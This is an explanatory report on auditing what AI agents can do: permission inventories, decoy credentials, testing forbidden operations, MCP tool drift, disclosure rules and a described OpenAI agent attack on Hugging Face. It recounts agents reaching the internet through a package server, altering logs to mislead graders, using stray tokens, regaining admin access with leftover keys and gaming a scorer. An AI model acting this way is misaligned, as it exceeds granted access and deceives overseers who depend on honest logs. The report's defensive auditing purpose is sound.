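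Parkinson and colleagues propose an intermediate level called an authority unit, which is one class of operation on one resource, such as writing the contents of one repository. Cloud and code platforms already sort permissions into such classes. Amazon's cloud service uses List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management, and GitHub's repository roles run from Read to Admin. With three classes (read, write and administer), the roughly 2,000 pairs in the earlier GitHub example would become 150 entries, three for each of the 50 repositories. If the token gives the same rights over all 50 repositories and they have the same owner, three entries are enough.

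Standard classes still need additions. Neither platform's list has a separate class for deletion, and neither would lead someone to record "fetch from outside" as an action of a package server. A practical rule is to split an entry when its owner would allow one part and refuse another. Under this rule, writing and deleting usually need separate entries, but adding and editing a comment can usually share one.

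### Which entries should come first?

A team can't repair everything at once, so even a short inventory needs an order. The team can rank entries by whether the operation can be undone and who would be affected. Operations that can't be undone and affect people outside the company come first. For the coding agent, these include sending requests to outside sites and reading or changing customers' data, if the database holds any. Writing to the package server comes next, because one bad file can spread to every machine that installs it. Writing to the repository can usually wait, since its history keeps the earlier versions.

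An action may be reversible through one route but not another, as with the dashboard and the script interface in the PocketOS case, so the record should state for each route whether the action can be undone. Actions that only read data also need care, because nobody can take back information that has left the company.

Simple rankings by type of operation miss this. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and they say openly that these weights do not capture confidentiality. They deal with it separately, by looking at which properties an agent's session combines: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. If φ is the share of these three properties that the session already has, they multiply the cost of further access by

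*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. It would be infinite with all three, so the system refuses the request. The proposal leaves open how well the scheme would work in practice, but the idea is useful for an inventory because entries that look modest separately can be dangerous together. If strangers can contribute text to the coding agent's repository, the agent has all three properties, because it reads that text, can read the database, and can send requests to outside sites.

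The order of entries is likely to be more reliable than labels such as "high risk". Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two different formulas. The rankings were fairly similar (correlation 0.73), but the formulas gave an agent the same risk label only 46% of the time.

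## How is the inventory tested and kept true?

An inventory can be wrong when a developer finishes it, and even a correct one becomes outdated when something around the agent changes. An auditor has to compare the inventory with the running system and repeat the comparison after certain changes.

### Four ways to check the list

**The auditor tries every operation the agent should not be able to perform.** These attempts have to use the agent's own sandbox, network and credentials, because a request that fails from an engineer's laptop may succeed from inside the sandbox. In the coding-agent example, the developer's repairs should have removed six of the 14 operations. The auditor tries each of the six, for example by trying to add a dummy file to the package server or deploy an empty program to the staging service. To test database access, the auditor uses the old credential from the staging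 logs, since an agent may have kept a copy. Before these tests, the auditor should check that a permitted operation succeeds, because a broken connection would also make the forbidden operations fail.

This test is needed even when a tool has a setting meant to restrict it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a fault in DBHub, a program that connects agents to databases. Version 0.22.2 carried out a call that changed the database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five trials.

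The auditor should also look for routes to an operation other than the one that someone repaired. For example, repeating the old attacks on OpenAI's rebuilt package server would not have revealed that agents could still leave messages in folder names. An auditor who asked whether one run could leave anything for another run to read would have been more likely to find this.

**Comparing logged actions with the inventory** shows which actions the inventory is missing. The best logs come from the services the agent uses, because a harness may record only that the agent ran a command. The agent must not be able to edit the logs. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to mislead the automatic grader, although none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors used.

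The auditor can plant **decoy credentials**, which are realistic passwords or keys that give access to nothing and raise an alarm when someone uses them. Each place an agent might look gets a different decoy, so an alarm also shows where the agent found it. In the example, a decoy in the staging logs could reveal the route to the database. Agents do pick up stray credentials. On 13 May 2026, an agent at OpenAI that couldn't find a file tried to get it with a Hugging Face user's token already exposed on the internet.

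If nobody can say whether an agent needs an operation, the team can remove the agent's access to it for a trial period and see which legitimate tasks fail. A week without failures proves little if the task that needs the operation runs once a month. The auditor should also read the logs during the trial, in case a task succeeded only because the agent found another route, as happened in Yang and colleagues' experiment after narrow tools failed.

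### What does a negative result prove?

A refused request shows only that one operation failed by one route, with one credential, at one time. The first agent at OpenAI that tried to reach the internet through the package server failed, but other agents succeeded 18 days later. An auditor who relied on the first attempt would have wrongly recorded that agents could not reach the internet through the server.

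Repeating similar tests doesn't necessarily help. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check that records a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when the tool is approved, then later compares new responses with that record. The researchers tested it on altered versions of ten tools. With 32 randomly selected inputs, the altered versions of eight tools passed only 0.6% of the time. The other two passed every time, however many inputs the researchers used, because none of the recorded inputs triggered the altered behaviour.

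Decoys raise a different problem, because they test what an agent does as well as what it can do. An agent may leave a decoy alone because it never found it, didn't need it or recognised it as a trap. Even if all runs are independent and alike, a clean record leaves room for rare behaviour. If an agent uses a decoy with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no use in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

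*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 runs without an alarm, the true rate at which agents use a credential they have found could still be about 1%, or around 100 agents in 10,000 runs. The runs at OpenAI were also not independent, because agents passed discoveries to one another.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends that evaluators examine both how an agent behaves and what unauthorised effects it could still cause. Removing a dangerous operation gives better protection than relying on a record of good behaviour.

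### Estimating how many entries are missing

Biologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If the fish have mixed evenly, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole lake. With *n*₁ fish in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* marked fish in the second, the estimated total is

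*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

This method is called capture-recapture. Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*, applied it to software inspection, where reviewers read a document or program for faults. Each reviewer's list counts as a catch, and a fault on both lists counts as a marked fish caught again. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* suggests using the estimated number of remaining faults to decide whether to inspect the document again.

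Auditors can use the same calculation for an inventory. Suppose one reads the coding agent's code and settings and finds 10 of the 14 operations. Another probes the system from the sandbox, without seeing the first list, and finds 9. Seven operations appear on both lists.

| | Found by probing | Missed by probing |
|---|---|---|
| Found by reading code | 7 | 3 |
| Missed by reading code | 2 | 2 (unknown to the auditors) |

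The estimate is 10 × 9 / 7, or about 13. The auditors have found 12 operations between them, so the formula implies that they missed one, when they actually missed two.

The formula assumes that an operation one auditor misses is no harder than any other for the second auditor to find. This assumption fails if, for example, both auditors miss the operations that read and write the database because neither opened the staging service's logs. Shared omissions like these make the lists overlap too much, which lowers the estimate. If two auditors work from the same documentation and produce identical lists, the formula implies that nothing is missing.

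The estimate is also fragile for short lists. If the overlap had been six instead of seven, the same formula would have given 15.

Researchers found similar problems in software inspection. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that software development doesn't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. The paper proposes correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections* (Padberg, 2002) cites studies that found such estimates "far too unreliable". These studies concern faults in software documents, so their findings may not apply to an inventory of an agent's operations.

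The estimate is therefore more useful for deciding to continue the search than for deciding to end it. If it is well above the number of operations found, the auditors should keep looking. If it implies that nothing is missing, they should try a method with different blind spots, such as reading the services' logs.

### Which changes call for a new check?

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat |
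|---|---|---|
| New version of a tool | Its options, or the effect of the same call | The tool's entries and the forbidden operations it could affect |
| Changed MCP tool description | When the model chooses the tool, and perhaps what the tool accepts | Comparison with the approved description and inputs |
| Wider credential | Every operation at the service that accepts it | The check of its actual rights, then the forbidden operations there |
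| Rebuilt service | Defaults, accounts and earlier repairs | All tests of that service |
| More capable model | Flaws and indirect routes the agent can use | Forbidden operations and decoys, using the new model |

Rolling back to an older version is also a change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* compared two versions of GitHub's MCP server. If an agent asked for a new repository and gave only a name, version 1.4.0 requested a private repository, while version 1.3.0 requested a public one. A team that rolled back to 1.3.0 to avoid a fault could accidentally start publishing its code.

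A credential can gain rights without any action by its holder, as Google's map keys did when they began to work for Gemini. The owner of each inventory entry therefore needs to check the credential's rights at the service from time to time, even if the team has changed nothing.

When a team rebuilds or repairs a service, it also has to remove what earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model at OpenAI found signing keys and code from the earlier attack in a part of the package server's cache that anyone could read. The agents used the keys and code to regain the administrator access obtained in that attack.

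A more capable model may have the same permissions as its predecessor but be able to exploit flaws that the older model could not. Refusals recorded with the older model are weak evidence about whether the newer one can exploit those flaws.

The whole inventory also needs regular checks, which can catch gaps that checks prompted by these events miss. OpenAI observes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which might prompt a check.

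### How often do MCP tools change?

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of each server's original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. An inventory made from the first versions would have been out of date for more than half of its tools, though many of the changes may have been harmless rewording.

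Two studies of the official MCP registry found very different rates of change. *Same Name, Different Server* found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 4.2% of cases, a server's remote address had moved to a different host while its name stayed the same. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a user who had already installed the server would receive no notice. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that only 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description.

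Much of the difference comes from which servers each study counted and over how long. The 51.1% figure excludes servers that had published only one version. Out of all 21,643 servers in the registry, the share is about 21%, over a period of up to eleven months. Bharti counted all servers present at the start of each 30-day period. Neither study could observe changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions.

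Bharti also tested whether an auditor could save work by rechecking only the servers that had changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Bharti instead recommends storing a fingerprint of each description (a short code computed from its text) and rechecking the server whenever the fingerprint changes. A regular sweep of the full registry covers new servers. A company can check the tool lists its agents receive in the same way.

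But a tool can change while its definition stays the same. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, keeping the version numbers fixed. Seven tools began to return different responses, three of them after a reinstallation of the same version. These changes did not necessarily widen the action surface, but comparing definitions would not have revealed them.

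These studies show how often developers change tools. None of them followed tools that particular users had approved, so the share of approvals that are outdated is still unknown.

### When should a user have to approve a tool again?

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) comes closest to measuring changes that matter for an approval. It compares successive releases of 39 MCP servers published between January 2025 and September 2026. One server, Desktop Commander, has a tool for running commands that at first accepted only a command and a time limit. The next release added a field for choosing the shell that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, so a programmer would call the change compatible. But a rule that allowed certain commands in one shell no longer determined what the agent could run.

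The researchers found 580 compatible changes to tools' inputs, of which 412 allowed something new. Many were minor, but at least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. Most of the 76 probably came from very few servers, since two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 changes flagged by an automatic first pass.

Ameur and colleagues also checked whether eight clients and security tools ask for a new approval when a tool's inputs widen. Six did not, and the researchers could not determine what the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do. One of the six, Vercel's toolkit for building agents, can report that a tool has changed, but only if a developer turns this feature on.

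Asking about every change has a cost, because people who see too many questions stop reading them. Ameur and colleagues counted how many new approvals each rule would have required for existing tools:

| Rule | New approvals | Compatible widenings accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ask after any change to a tool's definition | 2,004 | 0 of 412 |
| Ask after any change to its inputs | 1,197 | 0 of 412 |
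| Ask only if an old request might stop working | 617 | 412 of 412 |
| SchemaCaps: ask if the inputs may allow something new | 645 | 0 of 412 |

SchemaCaps caught every widening with only 28 more questions than the rule that caught none. It added about half a millisecond to each tool call. Deciding whether a changed tool needed approval usually took 22 milliseconds, though the slowest decision took 10.5 seconds. For someone who used all 39 servers, 645 questions would still come to about 31 a month. The evaluation did not measure how many of these questions users would consider unnecessary.

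SchemaCaps cannot detect when a tool's behaviour changes but its inputs stay the same. The check by Chen and colleagues can, if its test inputs trigger the change. In a trial with 16 tasks, an altered tool corrupted the agent's data in 15 of them without the check and 9 with it. The agent completed the same number of tasks either way, so a team that looked only at completed work would not have noticed the corruption. Each time the team checks a tool, it makes up to one extra call per test input, so the check suits tools that look things up better than tools that delete or send things.

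### Keeping the action surface small

A smaller action surface takes less work to test, and one way to shrink it is to make rights expire. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a few permanent rights and gets others for a limited time. More powerful rights expire sooner. In their example, an agent can keep read access to a repository for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20.

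Borrowed rights also use up a budget that refills over time. Let *E* be the total weight of the borrowed rights (again 1 for reading and 3 for writing) multiplied by the time the agent holds them. If the budget starts at *b* and refills at a rate *r*, then over a period *T*

*E* ≤ *b* + *rT* + *u*

where *u* is any extra credit the owner approves. With a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 per minute, the limit for one hour is 900. That would be enough to read 15 extra repositories for the whole hour, however the agent behaves. In practice the limit is tighter, because the system charges more for risky combinations and repeated requests.

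Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the effect with two simulated tasks. In one, an agent repairs a failing build. It reads the code first, then borrows write access and returns it after six minutes. This uses 93 units of the budget, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both read and write access for 20 minutes at the start. In the other, an agent receives a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, but a fixed rule stops it from publishing anything.

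These numbers come from settings chosen to illustrate the idea, so they are not measured costs. Nobody knows yet whether models would respond to the prices, or how often a tight budget would block legitimate work. The limit also restricts access, not harm, since an agent can copy a secret in seconds, and it would miss a token forgotten in a repository. Still, a team can use short-lived rights without waiting for the full system. GitHub already offers automated programs tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories.

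Agents can also expand what they can do during a run by acquiring new resources. Zhu and Wang's quarantine system checks the rights that come with each new resource and handles cases that a spending limit would miss, such as an agent opening four free accounts when its task allows one, or getting a refund for a server whose password still works. In tests with five kinds of resource, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The tests used harmless stand-ins and local containers, without real payments or cloud accounts, so they don't show how long a real provider would take to confirm a resource's rights. Developers would also have to write and maintain a separate check for each type of resource.

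Removing an unused interface is simpler, and it also protects against undiscovered flaws. If the coding agent doesn't need the metrics server, blocking the connection removes two operations at once. The disruption depends on what else relied on the connection, and a trial withdrawal is a practical way to find out. Owners can use logs to decide where to begin. Parkinson and colleagues propose that owners review any permanent right an agent has not used for a set period.

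### What has OpenAI changed, and what can outsiders verify?

OpenAI blocked access to Artifactory, its package server, from the research sandboxes on 20 July 2026 and later removed the server from them entirely. At first it also cut off all outgoing connections from the sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which isolate the code more strongly from the underlying computer. It also bans internet access for high-risk runs, except that some can use a service that supplies stored web content.

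That service needs the same tests as the package server. On 26 May, agents used OpenAI's earlier web cache, which was meant for reading web pages, to create a repository on Hugging Face with tokens they found online. One agent then set up a small program there to relay web requests.

OpenAI plans to test continuously and is developing tools that use its own models to look for flaws in software, supporting services and settings, and to check whether important restrictions still hold. It is also adding automatic probes of its security controls and decoys that raise an alarm. When OpenAI published the plan, its existing security teams were doing the first assessments, and the more autonomous, continuous testing was still in development.

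OpenAI's own models are useful testers because they may try the same routes as the agents they are testing. But they may also share those agents' blind spots, so OpenAI would learn more by adding human testers and models from other developers.

Outsiders can verify some of the repairs to Artifactory itself. Its maker, JFrog, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and validate the patches. One flaw has a public identifier, CVE-2026-66384, and other companies that run Artifactory can check whether their version includes the fix.

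The removal of Artifactory from OpenAI's sandboxes is much harder to verify because it happened inside a private network, and the evidence for it is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, not the repairs. OpenAI's plan for the testing programme includes no list of forbidden operations, test results or timetable that an outsider could compare with later events. To confirm either remedy, an independent tester would need access to a research sandbox and permission to try the forbidden operations from there.

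## Who has to know and disclose what an agent can do?

OpenAI built the models, the harness and the sandboxes in its research environment, so it could in principle have compiled the whole inventory itself. But most agents that businesses use are each built by several companies, and each company sees only part of the action surface.

### Which part can each company see?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes a chain that runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build agents on the model, to the businesses that deploy them. One of its examples is HubSpot Breeze, which lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. HubSpot relies on OpenAI's models and can't anticipate everywhere its customers will use the agents, and the customers can't inspect how the models behave.

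For a coding agent that uses another company's MCP server, the division looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's behaviour in tests; the tool list and results that the harness sends to the model | What the deployer's credentials and network allow |
| Agent maker | The harness, the declared tools and the default approval settings | The deployer's credentials and internal services |
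| Tool provider | The tool's code, any credential it holds and the calls it receives | The user's request and the agent's other tools |
| Deployer | The credentials it issued, its network and its internal services | The model's training and the code of other companies' tools |

The deployer is best placed to keep the inventory, because the credentials and the network usually determine most of the action surface. But it depends on the other parties to learn what a tool does and when it changes. Staufer and colleagues warn that when control is spread out like this, "no single entity bears clear responsibility". They add that documents describing only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

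Having one company fill every role doesn't solve the problem. In the environment behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was the model developer, the agent maker and the deployer. Some of its staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not heard of it.

The owners of outside services often know the least, since they may not realise that an agent is using them. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents published stable names and internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

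### What does the EU Code of Practice require?

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can add a model to this group based on criteria that include the model's access to tools.

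*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on these duties. The Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding, so a company that rejects the Code must show that it complies with the Act in another way. The Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing the Code in July 2025, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

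The Code lists "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" among the potential sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider. The infrastructure mentioned in the same entry is critical infrastructure that a model might control, not a lab's package servers. A separate entry covers "lack of appropriate infrastructure security". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the attention to tools as going beyond what companies did at the time. Still, considering tools as a source of risk is a much weaker duty than listing what an agent can do with them.

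Another provision comes closer to requiring an inventory. Signatories must keep "a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems" and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The description must explain how the software components feed into one another, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". A model developer that knows nothing about a customer's network therefore doesn't have to describe it. The customer has no matching duty, because this part of the Code applies to model providers and not to those who build systems with their models.

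Samwald and colleagues also require each signatory to write a Model Report that justifies why a model's risks are acceptable, and to update it if something materially undermines that justification. One of their examples is access to additional tools. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before putting the new version on the market. However, the company itself judges whether a change is material, and an engineer who connects one more internal server to a sandbox may never think of the Model Report.

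The Code can also expand what an agent can do during testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes an appendix that requires evaluations to match the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it, for example by adapting the scaffolding and tools. This makes the results more realistic, but an evaluation sandbox then needs a tool inventory as much as a product does.

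After a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory has five days to send the authorities an initial report, including the chain of events. A root cause analysis, covering any safeguards that failed, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The five days start when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time before it has to report. If this duty applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July 2026, five days after it connected the attack to its model and twelve days after agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

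Other rules leave similar gaps. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out baseline security for AI but is voluntary. CISA's BOD 23-02 is binding, but only on US federal agencies, and it concerns network equipment.

### What do companies disclose about their agents?

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and chose 30 agents that were publicly available, suited to general tasks and able to work with little supervision. They recorded 45 facts about each as of 31 December 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% responded, but only four offered substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents, so the Index measures what companies disclose, not how safe their agents are.

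Eight of the 45 facts recorded for each agent concern safety. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Safety information was missing most often for agents that businesses use to automate their work (66% of entries) and least often for chat assistants (44%). Only nine agents had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. Twenty supported MCP, so their users may be able to add tools that the agent's maker has never examined.

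AI developers often publish a system card, a report on a system's abilities, risks and tests. Staufer and colleagues found cards covering the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only two. OpenAI's evaluations of ChatGPT Agent included hacking ability, autonomy and resistance to manipulation. The agent works on a hosted virtual computer with a browser and a command line, and Staufer and colleagues describe its network access as "limited".

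An inventory should show what that limit still allows. OpenAI's research sandboxes also had limited access, but they could still reach the package server. A reader would need to know which services the sandbox can reach, what those services can contact in turn, and which credentials the sandbox holds.

Even the best-documented agents can have undisclosed functions. Claude Code was the only agent with public information for all eight safety entries, yet the accidental release of its source code revealed dozens of flags for unreleased features. Manus, whose code editor Rehberger exposed to the internet, had public information for only one of the eight. HubSpot said an outside company had tested Breeze's security but published neither the method nor the results.

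*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) described the first edition of the Index a year earlier and reported a similar imbalance. Developers wrote freely about what their agents could do for customers and much less about managing the risks. The second edition used different selection criteria, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure has improved.

Neither edition would have helped with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the Index covers only products that the public can use. Outsiders know about those agents mostly from reports published after the attack. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) describes a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page report from METR and Redwood Research. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's own report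 was more technical, with lines of code and evidence from its systems.

OpenAI disclosed some details that belong in an inventory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Recording that access in an inventory would have been more useful before the agents used it.

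### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in an insecure environment with too little oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. These claims are allegations made "based on information and belief", not findings.

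In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta considers OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance under state law because it could endanger the public and critical infrastructure. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

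Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how much detail a prediction needed to include. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the exact route the agents took into Hugging Face. But anyone who listed the package server's connections would have seen that it could provide a route to the internet. By 27 June, staff had also noticed agents using it to reach other systems. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says this is clear only in hindsight.

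Pusateri's point about other labs has some support. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. This makes OpenAI look less unusual, but the risk still looks foreseeable. In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR published a report on 44 incidents at major AI companies, including some in which agents escaped from sandboxes. OpenAI was one of the companies that contributed information.

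The two sides also dispute what OpenAI has disclosed. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to.

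Other states besides California are also seeking information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that Pennsylvania is joining a coalition of 15 states, and Alabama has sent its own subpoena. An existing inventory would give all these investigators the same starting point. Without one, each has to work out which systems to ask about, and may not know to ask about a package server.

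### METR's call for independent investigations

Soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that AI companies keep a systematic log of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

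METR proposes that investigators establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months and suggests that a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts.

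METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI met part of this standard. The investigators spoke to staff and received transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier weeks when a repair might have prevented the attack.

METR's questions are mostly about why a model misbehaved. An investigation of the action surface would also need evidence such as the settings of each shared service, the rights of each credential and the firewall rules at the time. Companies may overwrite these records when they rebuild a system. A dated inventory would preserve some of this information even if nobody had expected an incident.

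### Should companies publish their inventories?

The people an agent puts at risk often have no contract with the company that runs it. Hugging Face couldn't ask what OpenAI's research agents could reach, because it didn't know they existed. If companies published what their agents can do, these outsiders could check a company's claims and notice what it had overlooked, and so could customers and researchers.

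The main objection is that attackers could use an inventory as a guide. Staufer and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, since a record of missing safeguards could direct attackers to weak products. They decided that the benefits outweighed this risk, partly because they reported only already public information. That reasoning doesn't apply to a full inventory, which lists internal services and the routes to them. An attacker who knew that a company's package server forwards requests to outside sites could plant instructions telling the agent to use that server.

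Secrecy offers little protection for interfaces that strangers can already reach. The intruder at TeleMessage needed about 20 minutes to find the heap dump, and many MCP servers give their tool lists to anyone who connects. The owner of such an interface should close it, whether or not an inventory mentions it. Secrecy is more valuable for internal services with known weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed yet.

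Agents may read a published inventory too. The agents at OpenAI had read the paper about ExploitGym and used it to work out how the scorer might check their answers. An agent that couldn't finish a task could use a list of internal services and their unneeded functions in much the same way.

As a compromise, a company could show its full inventory only to auditors or regulators. The Code of Practice already treats Model Reports this way. The AI Office receives them without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require, while the public gets a summary, and the company can remove anything from it that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The same arrangement could work for inventories, though a Model Report covers a model's risks and needn't list each operation an agent can perform.

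However, an audit's usefulness depends on what the auditors can access. OpenAI chose the week that METR and Redwood Research examined, and California says it couldn't get a full list of incidents even with subpoenas. If the audit is also confidential, the public can't tell whether it was thorough.

A company could reduce this problem by publishing facts about the audit that would be little help to an attacker. These might include who did the audit and when, which environments it covered, whether any sandbox could reach the internet through another service, and how many forbidden operations succeeded before the company blocked them. The names of services, the routes and the rights of each credential would stay with the auditor. If an incident later involved an environment the audit supposedly covered, outsiders would at least know which claim to question.
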